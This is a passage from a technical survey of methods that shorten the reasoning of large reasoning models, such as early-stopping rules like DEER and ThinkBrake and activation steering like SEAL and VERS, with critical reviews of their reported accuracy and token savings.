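Choosing which problems to stop reasoning about early helps less than it seems from the averages. The simple version saves 7.9% of tokens for each percentage point of accuracy lost, and the selective version saves 8.4%. The selective version is more accurate mostly because it cuts less reasoning.

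By changing the classifiers' thresholds, Kang and colleagues got savings from 12.0%, with a loss of one point of accuracy, to 40.7%, with a loss of 8.1 points. The mildest setting did about as well as suppressing every recheck on the same model, which saved 11.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the EDS experiment. Ending the reasoning early can save much more than suppressing rechecks, but the larger savings reduce accuracy more.

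### Trial answers at "Wait"

More elaborate rules estimate whether the answer is ready. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the structure these rules share. Each one specifies when to examine the trace, what to measure, which value is high enough, and what text to insert to end the reasoning.

DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, works as follows:

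1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".
2. The program replaces that word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a tentative answer.
3. The program takes the highest next-token probability at each position of that answer and averages them. This average is the confidence *C*. Like the certainty score in CGRS, it can hide a single doubtful digit.
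4. If *C* exceeds a threshold, the program writes the closing marker after the existing reasoning, and the model gives its final answer.
5. Otherwise the program deletes the tentative answer, restores the word and lets the model continue.

The first version of the paper reports that DEER shortened the responses of four distilled DeepSeek models by about 30–43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. But the baselines were weak. Without intervention, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 with an average of 3,787 tokens, whereas *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports 49.5% for the same model. A low limit on response length would explain both the short responses and the low score, and would favour any method that makes the model answer sooner.

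Yang et al. (2026), the ICLR version of the DEER paper, covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks. It reports that DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1–80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0%. Other groups have not consistently reproduced the accuracy gains. DEER lowered average accuracy on six of the seven models in the CGRS comparison, and Song and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0% on Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

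For the overconfident Qwen3 models, DEER also requires the model to produce the closing marker on its own after writing the tentative answer. On MATH500, *When Is Thinking Enough?* found that this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

### The probability of stopping

ThinkBrake uses the closing marker directly and needs no tentative answer. At the end of each sentence, the program compares the probability of the marker with that of the most likely other token. It ends the reasoning if

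log(*p*(best other token) / *p*(closing marker)) ≤ τ

Song and colleagues chose τ = 0.1 for most models, using a small set of separate problems. Since *e*^0.1 = 1.105, the program ends the reasoning when the best other token is at most 10.5% more probable than the marker. If "So" has a probability of 30% and the marker has 28%, the log ratio is 0.07 and the reasoning ends. If the marker's probability is 25% instead, the log ratio is 0.18 and the model continues.

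The researchers prove that, when the model always picks its most likely token, this rule is equivalent to adding τ·*T* to the marker's logit at the end of each sentence. At a temperature of 0.6 that adds only 0.06, so most of the effect probably comes from removing the randomness of sampling. Ordinary sampling would pick a marker with a 28% probability about one time in four, while ThinkBrake stops every time.

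A ByteDance study supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that the end-of-reasoning marker was consistently the most likely next token at the end of reasoning paths in which the model had high overall confidence. Ordinary sampling often misses those paths.

Song and colleagues compared ThinkBrake with NoWait, the ban on reflection words, on four mathematics and two science benchmarks:

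| Model | Accuracy without intervention | ThinkBrake: accuracy | ThinkBrake: tokens saved | NoWait: accuracy | NoWait: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% | 80.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% | 74.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% | 79.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% | 77.5% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% | 59.4% | 29.8% |
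| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% |

ThinkBrake kept average accuracy almost unchanged on four models. Average accuracy fell considerably on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model on which the researchers chose τ, mainly because of drops of 9.9 points on AIME 2024 and 13.4 on AIME 2025. On function-calling tasks, average accuracy rose for two models and fell for four.

*Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) uses a related signal, the model's uncertainty about what would follow the closing marker. It reports savings of 12–22% on MATH500 and AIME 2025 without a loss of accuracy. A small local model can measure this uncertainty for a larger one, and the researchers tried this with Claude 3.7. The local model must read the larger model's reasoning trace, which rules the method out for current Claude models.

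### Detecting a finished solution in the activations

*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small detector that reads the model's activations at one late layer. The researchers used GPT-4o to divide 284 responses to MATH500 problems into separate attempts and check each attempt's answer. They labelled every token up to the end of the first correct attempt "efficient" and every later token "overthinking", then trained the detector to predict these labels. During generation, the detector gives each token a score between 0 and 1. When the score passes 0.5, the program goes back to the last sentence or line break, deletes what follows and prompts the model for its final answer.

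In 273 of the 284 responses the first attempt was correct, so the detector could have learned to stop at any second attempt. To prevent this, the researchers added traces with a wrong first attempt and a correct second one. In 15 natural traces where the model corrected itself, the original detector stopped too soon in ten, and the detector trained with the added traces did so in two.

A model's activations contain information about correctness that its confidence may lack. A simple classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations gave an average score of 0.80 just after correct solutions and 0.36 just after wrong ones, although the model ended both with similar phrases.

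Across five models, including Google's Gemma-4-12B from 2026, and five benchmarks, ROM shortened responses by 28–77% (45% on average). Accuracy was at least as high as without intervention in 22 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. In tests on two of the models, keeping the same share of the reasoning but cutting it off without regard to content lowered accuracy by 4.8–19.6 points, so the detector's stopping points are good ones. ROM also reduced total waiting time on those two models by 20–70%.

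However, the experiment stopped every response at 8,192 tokens. Under that limit, Qwen3-8B solved 27.0% of AIME 2025 without intervention and 27.3% with ROM. Kang and colleagues measured 70.8% for the same model when it used an average of 22,998 tokens. ROM thus does not visibly reduce accuracy when the model would run out of tokens anyway, but the result is little evidence of how ROM affects hard problems that need 20,000 tokens.

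Any learned detector should also beat a fixed token limit, which needs no training. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares the two on 15 combinations of model and task. In one example, a learned rule saved 17 percentage points more tokens than a fixed limit that met the same requirement.

### How often a model abandons a right answer

Stopping early could improve accuracy as well as save tokens if models often reason their way out of right answers. *Thinking Past the Answer*, from June 2026, tests this by asking the model for an answer after every step of a finished trace and finding the first step at which the answer is right. The reasoning after that step was merely verbose if the final answer is also right, and harmful if the final answer is wrong.

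Most of the experiments use models that reason about images, but two use text alone:

| Model and benchmark | Final accuracy | Right at some point, wrong at the end | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

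The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding, so it adds no evidence. Its standard is also easy to meet by guessing. A model that guessed independently at ten points on a question with four options would be right at least once in 1 − 0.75^10 = 94% of cases, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps.

The researchers reply that random guessing should produce more harm on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. On the image benchmarks they found the opposite: harm occurred in 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved open ones. This is good evidence against pure guessing, but it does not rule out that the model wavers between two plausible answers and never has good grounds for the right one.

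A live rule that stopped the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps shortened the image models' traces from an average of 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which a model had a right answer and lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some traces evidently move from right to wrong and back again, and the rule stopped them before they returned to the right answer.

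### Why hindsight overstates the gain

Guan, Li and colleagues measured the best possible stopping points on a much larger scale in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026). They collected 92,448 traces from six open models on AIME, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They split each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from the end of every step. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below that maximum.

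From these measurements they calculated a frontier, which gives the highest accuracy that any choice of stopping points could achieve for a given number of tokens. They did this for three kinds of choice:

| What the program may choose | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For each question, full reasoning or none | 71.4% | about 73% |
| For each question, a token limit | 35.0% | about 76% |
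| For each trace, a stopping point | 14.2% | about 81% |

Full reasoning reached 72.3%. Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, one of each kind, including ThinkBrake, and all three fell short of their frontiers.

Part of that gap arises only because the best point is chosen after the results are known. Suppose that the true accuracy is 50% at every point of a trace, so that continuing neither helps nor harms. An average trace has about 33 points to test. With 16 answers at each, the best point would have about 12 right answers by luck, or 75%. The study would record a loss of about 25 percentage points and label more than half of the trace as overthinking.

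Real traces often give nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, which leaves less room for luck, but luck still affects the results. When Guan and colleagues used only four of the 16 answers at each point, the measured loss rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points. The loss was still falling between 12 and 16 answers, so more answers would probably reduce it further. It was 17.0 points on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options can succeed, and only 1.8 on MATH500.

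The second problem is that the best stopping point depends on the correct answer, and collecting more answers at each point would not solve this. Suppose that in two traces the model moves from answer A to answer B and back, with the same confidence each time. If A is right for one problem and B for the other, the best stopping points differ, but the evidence available to a stopping rule during generation would be the same.

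Rules learned from finished traces have the same limit. *TERMINATOR* (2026), for example, uses the earliest point at which a trace reached its own final answer, but a model may still change an answer after first writing it.

Zhou and colleagues took the first checkpoint at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a right answer to a MATH500 problem, so that their selection didn't depend on how the trace ended. They then let the model continue four times from there. Across 379 such checkpoints, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of them, the model kept the right answer in all four continuations. The losses came mostly from a few problems.

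The possible gain from stopping was also small. A program that knew the answers and stopped each trace at its best checkpoint gained 1.8 points on the 1.5B model and 2.5 on the 7B model. That agrees well with Guan and colleagues, who found a loss of 2.8 points for the 7B model on MATH500. None of the 44 practical settings that Zhou and colleagues tried on the 1.5B model, or the 21 they tried on the 7B model, raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. These tests limited traces to 4,096 tokens.

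ThinkBrake reports the same contrast for a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Stopping at the best points, chosen with the answers known, raised accuracy by 8% on a mix of mathematics and tool tasks and removed 72% of the reasoning tokens. The live rule removed 26.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by four points on the mathematics and science benchmarks.

Continued reasoning can do some harm. Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at random points of stored traces and found that accuracy can fall later in a trace by more than their model of sampling noise predicts. But the common observation that longer traces are less accurate is poor evidence of this harm. In Zhou and colleagues' data, average accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points.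 The average fell because traces with right answers tended to finish and drop out of it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether further reasoning protects the answer. At 90 points where the model had a right answer, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the answer was a different number. Only 32.2% of the answers were right if they ended the reasoning there, compared with 93.6% if they let the model continue, which was almost the same as the 94.4% without the false statement. Later reasoning can therefore repair a serious error that would have remained if a rule had stopped the reasoning at that point.

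### What makes a model stop by itself

Researchers could design better stopping rules if they knew what makes a model end its trace. In 2026, an independent researcher tested Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and proposed that a small group of components near the end of the network raises the logit of the closing marker when the model has just stated an answer that matches the one it has already computed internally.

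The components are mostly MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. One MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40% of the marker's logit, and the top eight components together contributed 71%. With four of the MLPs disabled, the model still wrote coherent text but could not stop.

The main test took the sentence in which the model had stated its final answer and inserted it earlier in the same trace. The researcher then recorded how often the closing marker became the most likely next token:

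| Inserted sentence | Marker most likely |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, after the point where the answer had settled | 94% |
| The model's own answer, before that point | 16% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to another problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that states no answer | 0% |

The wording of an answer is thus not enough to raise the marker's probability, and neither is the right number if it appears too early. The probability stayed very low until the model wrote a final answer sentence, then jumped. This would explain why ThinkBrake saves little on some models, since the marker's probability rarely comes close to the top token's before such a sentence. It would also explain why DEER's extra condition works, because the tentative answer supplies the sentence that the mechanism responds to.

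The model might continue after a wrong number to resolve the contradiction with its preceding reasoning, which would require no special matching mechanism. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier one also transferred the decision to stop in about 99% of cases, but that state contains nearly everything that determines the next token, so the result does not isolate a circuit. The researcher found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B on MATH500, but not yet in larger models or on other kinds of task. A match with the model's own computed answer also does not guarantee that the answer is right.

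### Cutting the end or suppressing a check midway

Ending the reasoning once an answer appears does not change the text before that point, so the first candidate answer is as good as it would have been otherwise. Suppression changes the text while the model is still working towards that answer. For example, banning the word "Alternatively" can prevent the rethink that would have led to it.

The AIME results from Song and colleagues fit this difference. NoWait lowered accuracy for all six models in both years, by an average of 9.3 points. ThinkBrake lowered it in seven of the 12 cases, with an average change of −3.0 points. NoWait's scores seem to come from single runs of 30 problems, so each one is uncertain, but a drop in all 12 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

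The disadvantage of a cut is that it removes all later rechecks and rethinks. If only one recheck is suppressed, the model can still find the error later or change its strategy. A cut also can't shorten the reasoning before the first answer, which took up 52–83% of the tokens in the models Kang and colleagues studied.

Cutting a trace short is easier to evaluate than suppressing steps within it. A cut leaves the earlier text unchanged, so researchers can store one full trace and test many stopping rules on it, as Guan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did. Researchers can also read the text each rule would have removed. Suppression requires a new rollout for every setting, and random differences between rollouts obscure its effect.

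But the closing marker does not always end the reasoning. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) finds that the four models it studied may keep reasoning in their answers after a program inserts the marker. They tended to continue for longer when the cut had removed more reasoning. Making the models pay more attention to the marker reduced the problem. Song and colleagues count only tokens before the marker, so they would overstate their savings wherever this happens.

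Programming tasks pose a different problem for methods that request tentative answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that a programming answer averages about 600 tokens and often begins with standard template code, so requesting only the beginning reveals little, while requesting the whole answer uses many tokens. They also found that some correct answers given after an early stop had weaker reasoning behind them. A reader who needs to verify such an answer may have to work through the skipped reasoning.

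## Steering a model's internal activations

Steering changes the activations the model uses to compute its next token, so it can make a type of reasoning step less likely however the model would have phrased it. By contrast, a word ban blocks particular tokens, and an early stop removes everything after a certain point. The ROM detector of Wang and colleagues reads activations to decide when to stop, but doesn't change them.

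### Making and adding a steering vector

Researchers first label steps in a set of traces by behaviour, using keywords or another language model. They record the model's activations at one layer for these steps, then average the activations separately for steps with and without the behaviour. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

*s* = mean(steps without the behaviour) − mean(steps with it)

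During generation, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the activation *h* at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α · *s*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α makes the behaviour more frequent.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations before two rechecks are (4, 1) and (6, 3), and those before two ordinary steps are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so *s* = (−3, 1). The model now reaches the activation (5, 3). Suppose also that the later layers give "Wait" a logit of half the first number and "So" a logit of half the second, and that no other token is likely:

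| α | Activation | Logit of "Wait" | Logit of "So" | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 3) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 1 | (2, 4) | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | (−1, 5) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

At α = 2 the activation lies outside the range of all four examples, so the later layers may respond unpredictably. The vector also changes the second number, which might encode something unrelated to checking, such as the language of the text. The averages reflect every difference between the two groups, so if most of the labelled rechecks came late in their traces, the vector would partly point from "late" to "early".

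### Making behaviours more or less frequent

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made vectors for four behaviours: backtracking (abandoning the current approach for another), expressing uncertainty, testing an example and adding outside knowledge. They left out restating the task and ordinary deduction because models without reasoning training do these about as much as reasoning models.

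The researchers collected traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving, and used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in them. The averages for each behaviour included the token just before it began, where the model selects that behaviour. The researchers then estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the next-token probabilities, and chose the layer with the largest effect, ignoring early layers that mostly represent individual words. This was layer 12 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layers 15–18 in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and layers 24–29 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, depending on the behaviour.

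On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, so it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without much effect on the others.

The steering test measured how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers were right. It also limited responses to 1,000 tokens, far fewer than these models write on hard mathematics problems. The test is therefore good evidence that steering can control reflection, but not that steering saves tokens without reducing accuracy.

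### A direction the base model already had

A reasoning model is made by training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to reason at length. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated whether backtracking comes from this training. They generated 300 traces with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then ran the same text through both this model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The best activations to use were those 8–13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

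The researchers measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm":

| Source of the vector | Added to the reasoning model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | More backtracking | No backtracking |
| Reasoning model | More backtracking | No backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random vectors with 4,096 numbers, the size of this model's activations, typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. Some similarity is expected because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both read the same text.

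The base model did not react to either vector. Ward and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to respond to an existing signal, rather than creating the whole mechanism. The base model's vector does not directly raise the logit of the word "Wait", so the signal is not simply a preference for that word. It may represent something more abstract, such as a problem with the preceding text.

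This direction is only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. The vector increased backtracking much more than five control interventions, but random noise also had some effect. The study covers one reasoning model, and its main tests induce backtracking rather than suppress it.

### SEAL and its accuracy gains

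*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to save tokens. It splits traces into "thoughts" at blank lines and sorts these thoughts by keyword. Reflection thoughts contain "Wait", "verify" or similar words and mostly correspond to rechecks. Transition thoughts contain phrases such as "Alternatively" or "another approach" and correspond to rethinks. All others are execution thoughts, which carry out the solution.

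The vector is the average activation for execution thoughts minus the average for the other two kinds. Chen and colleagues computed it from the model's own responses to 1,000 training problems from MATH. During generation, they added the vector at the end of every thought with α = 1, at layer 20 in the two distilled models and layer 55 in QwQ-32B-Preview.

The researchers tested SEAL with greedy decoding, where the model picks its most likely token, and with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Each cell shows accuracy without SEAL, accuracy with SEAL, and the tokens saved. The LiveCodeBench evaluation used 400 programming problems.

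| Model | MATH500, greedy | MATH500, sampling | LiveCodeBench, greedy | LiveCodeBench, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 (30%) | 79.9 → 81.6 (26%) | 18.5 → 28.5 (16%) | 29.6 → 32.2 (15%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4 (21%) | 89.7 → 91.3 (19%) | 44.5 → 51.7 (13%) | 49.7 → 56.3 (11%) |
| QwQ-32B (preview version for greedy) | 90.4 → 91.0 (19%) | 91.1 → 92.5 (13%) | 62.5 → 63.5 (12%) | 76.2 → 82.8 (12%) |

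The 11-point gain in the abstract was measured on the smallest model with greedy decoding. Switching to sampling without SEAL raised that model's accuracy by 12.9 points, and SEAL then added only 1.7. Greedy decoding can trap small models in endless repetition, and Chen and colleagues say that SEAL helps prevent this. Much of the 11-point gain therefore seems to come from fixing a problem that ordinary sampling mostly avoids.

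With sampling, the gains on MATH500 are 1.4–1.7 points, which is within the noise for each model. The programming gains of 6.6 points on the two larger models are about three to four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A limit on response length could explain part of them.

Steering cut the 7B model's average response time on 50 MATH500 problems from 94.6 seconds to 63.5, because adding a vector requires almost no computation.

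SEAL suppresses reflections (rechecks) and transitions (rethinks) together. On the 7B model with greedy decoding, weakening only reflections gave 88.6% on MATH500, weakening only transitions gave 87.8%, and weakening both gave 89.4%. Steering away from execution thoughts lowered accuracy to 65.0%. Suppressing reflections and transitions more strongly left even fewer of them but did not always work better.

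Chen and colleagues justify suppression partly by observing that wrong responses contain more reflections and transitions than right ones at the same difficulty level. But a model struggling with a problem will reconsider more and fail more often, so the correlation does not show that reconsidering causes the failures.

### When a stronger push stops working

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, studied what happens as the push gets stronger. They made an "overthinking" vector *r* from two sets of questions. In the redundant set, all five of the model's responses exceeded 16,000 tokens and contained many hesitation words. In the concise set, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained none. The program then removes the part of each activation that lies along *r*, at every layer and token:

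*h*′ = *h* − α · (*r* · *h*) · *r*

Because *r* has length 1, this multiplies the component along *r* by 1 − α. The component becomes zero at α = 1, and at α = 1.5 it has half its original size and the opposite sign.

On MATH500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, increasing α shortened responses at first, but the effect levelled off. When α exceeded 1.5, responses grew longer again, almost to their original length. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, the steered model wrote a 1 followed by an endless row of zeros.

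The researchers attribute this to parts of *r* that are unrelated to overthinking. The way they collected the activations makes such parts likely. The two sets contain different questions, so *r* also reflects how hard a question is. The researchers also read the activation at the end of the response for redundant questions, but at the end of the prompt for concise ones.

To fix this, they find the few directions along which the recorded activations vary most and keep only the part of *r* that lies within them. Ten directions accounted for over 70% of the variation. In the two-number example, if activations varied almost entirely in the first number, this step would turn (−3, 1) into (−3, 0). The projected vector could be used with a larger α and cut tokens by up to 71% on mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. However, difficulty is probably one of the main ways activations vary,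 so the projection may not remove its effect on *r*.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that a constant push away from overthinking, with no target, can carry the model past efficient reasoning into underthinking. It also reports that efficient steps occupy a compact region of the activation space, which suggests a target to steer towards.

### Changing the push during the trace

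*Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReBalance, a method that varies both the strength and the sign of the steering. ReBalance measures the model's confidence in each step as the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at every token in that step. It also tracks how much confidence varies over recent steps.

ReBalance treats low confidence with high variance as a sign of overthinking, because the model seems to be switching between approaches. It treats high confidence with low variance as a sign of underthinking, because the model may have settled on an approach too soon. For example, four steps with confidences of 0.90, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.023, while four with confidences of 0.96, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 have a variance of 0.00005. ReBalance gets its cut-offs from a small set of training problems.

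The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of these two groups. At the first token of each step, the program steers the model towards commitment if it seems to be overthinking and towards exploration if it seems to be underthinking. Li and colleagues report shorter responses and higher accuracy on four models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, across nine benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming.

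ReBalance and CGRS respond to confidence in nearly opposite ways. CGRS suppresses reflection when the model is certain of its tentative answer, while ReBalance encourages exploration when the model has been confident for several steps. CGRS measures confidence in the answer and ReBalance measures confidence in the wording of each step, but both will often be high at the same time. The earlier evidence doesn't show which response is better. Confident tentative answers are often wrong, which favours ReBalance. But confidence tends to settle at a high level in correct traces and fluctuate in incorrect ones, so ReBalance may add reasoning to traces that are already right and push uncertain ones to commit to a wrong approach.

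In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) train a network with under a million weights to control when a model is steered. The network can repeatedly add a vector associated with step-by-step reasoning to the model's activations, or stop. Each addition is weaker than the last by a constant factor, which limits the total change. If the first addition has strength 1 and each later one is 60% as strong as the one before, the total can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times the vector. He and Tang report 30–50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, with equal or better accuracy.

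The direction can also depend on where the model is in its solution. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) build a bank of vectors and choose among them during generation. To build the bank, they take 200 problems and find the points between steps where the model is least certain of its next token. At each point the model writes 32 possible next steps, and another language model judges which ones make progress. The vectors point from the average unhelpful step towards the helpful ones. The researchers then group the vectors by the activation the model had just before the step.

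During generation, the program acts only when the model's uncertainty at the start of a step is in roughly the top fifth. It finds the group whose activations are closest to the current activation, picks one of that group's vectors at random and applies it until the step ends. It applies the vector more strongly when uncertainty is higher.

The method aims to get more right answers from a few rollouts, not to save tokens. Qwen3-8B's average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 75.2% to 81.9%. Qwen3-14B improved by similar amounts. Ignoring the current activation when choosing a vector did more damage than removing any other part of the method, and lowered the four-attempt score by up to a relative 5%. A single fixed vector, as in SEAL, therefore probably loses some accuracy,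 because a vector that helps at one point may work poorly at another.

### VERS, from construction to results

VERS keeps a fixed vector but makes it by editing text. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on the activations of a third. The first describes an activation in words, and the second reads the description and rebuilds the activation. Vitenko trained such a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and made the vector as follows:

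1. Take one correct trace, for a problem from AIME 2025, and find the 35 paragraph breaks that come just before a reflection word such as "Wait" or "But".
2. Have the first model describe the activation at each break. The last paragraph of each description predicts what comes next, for example that the model will ask whether it made a mistake.
3. Replace that paragraph with a fixed text predicting that the derivation will continue.
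4. Have the second model rebuild an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Scale the 35 differences to length 1, average them and scale the result to length 1. This gives the vector *N*.

During generation the program needs neither of the two models. After the first 256 tokens, it changes the activation at every paragraph break in the trace:

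*h*′ = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · *N*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation, so at α = 1 the push is as long as the activation. If *N* is at right angles to the activation, this push turns the activation by 45 degrees. Random vectors of the same length did not shorten responses, so the shortening depends on the vector's direction.

To use the vector in larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map between their activations. The strength needed separate tuning for each model. The table compares 400 MATH problems with 128 harder competition problems:

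| Model | MATH: accuracy without steering | MATH: change (points) | MATH: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy without steering | Competitions: change (points) | Competitions: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
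| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

Steering saves the least where it lowers accuracy the most. The pattern also appears within MATH500, where the 1.7B model lost no accuracy on the easiest of five difficulty levels but lost 8.2 points on the hardest. Vitenko notes that one would expect this if more of the checks a model makes on hard problems are necessary, although other effects of steering could also contribute.

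On easy problems, prompting the model to be concise works almost as well as VERS. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, VERS cut the 1.7B model's token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Asking the model to solve concisely and avoid repetition cut token use by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Vitenko also ran several published methods on the same 400 MATH problems with the same model, which removes many of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare:

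| Method on Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |
| VERS, α = 1 | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| Reflection words banned everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| VERS, α = 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Reflection words banned only where VERS acts | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 |

Halving the strength of VERS kept most of the saving and cut the accuracy loss by about half, so α = 1 was too strong here. Every method lowered accuracy, including SEAL, which had raised it in Chen and colleagues' own tests. The accuracy differences between most methods are within the noise, but banning reflection words everywhere looks clearly worse than half-strength VERS.

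Steering can shorten reasoning with less loss of accuracy than stopping it. On 387 GSM8K-style questions, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same tentative answer four times in a row. Returning that answer at once lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with normal reasoning, and closing the trace lowered it by 3.9 points. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +2.7.

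### Why the vector can't pick out the useful checks

Vitenko examined 1,000 unsteered traces from the 1.7B model on MATH training problems and requested a tentative answer before and after each reflection. Only 1.8% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41% the answer stayed right, and in most of the others it stayed wrong. Long and colleagues could not separate these last two outcomes in their audit. But many of the wrong answers may come from unfinished solutions, so a reflection that left the answer wrong could still have helped the model reach a right answer later.

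If the model represented useful and useless reflections differently, a vector could suppress only the useless ones. Vitenko made one vector from reflections that left a right answer unchanged and another from reflections that corrected a wrong one. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98–0.99, so they pointed in almost the same direction. Steering with the first vector lowered accuracy on hard MATH problems by 3.7 points, while steering with *N* lowered it by 3.3.

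A simple classifier on the activations was better at predicting when a useful check was about to start. It scored a paragraph break before a useful check higher than another break 84% of the time. Vitenko used it to switch steering off where a useful check seemed likely, but accuracy was no better than with random switching, and the saving fell from 29.5% to 20.1%.

Much of this is because useful checks are rare. A classifier of that quality might catch 76% of useful checks with a false-alarm rate of 24%. If 18 of 1,000 breaks led to useful checks, it would protect about 14 of those but also leave about 236 of the others unsteered. The true share of useful breaks is lower than 18 in 1,000, because many breaks are not followed by any check.

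Adding checks brought no visible benefit either. With the vector reversed at α = 0.25, the 1.7B model wrote 53 paragraphs with reflection words per response instead of 29, and accuracy changed by −0.6 points (interval −3.5 to +2.3). The model solved only about 55% of these questions, so it had room to improve.

### Removing the parts that judge an answer

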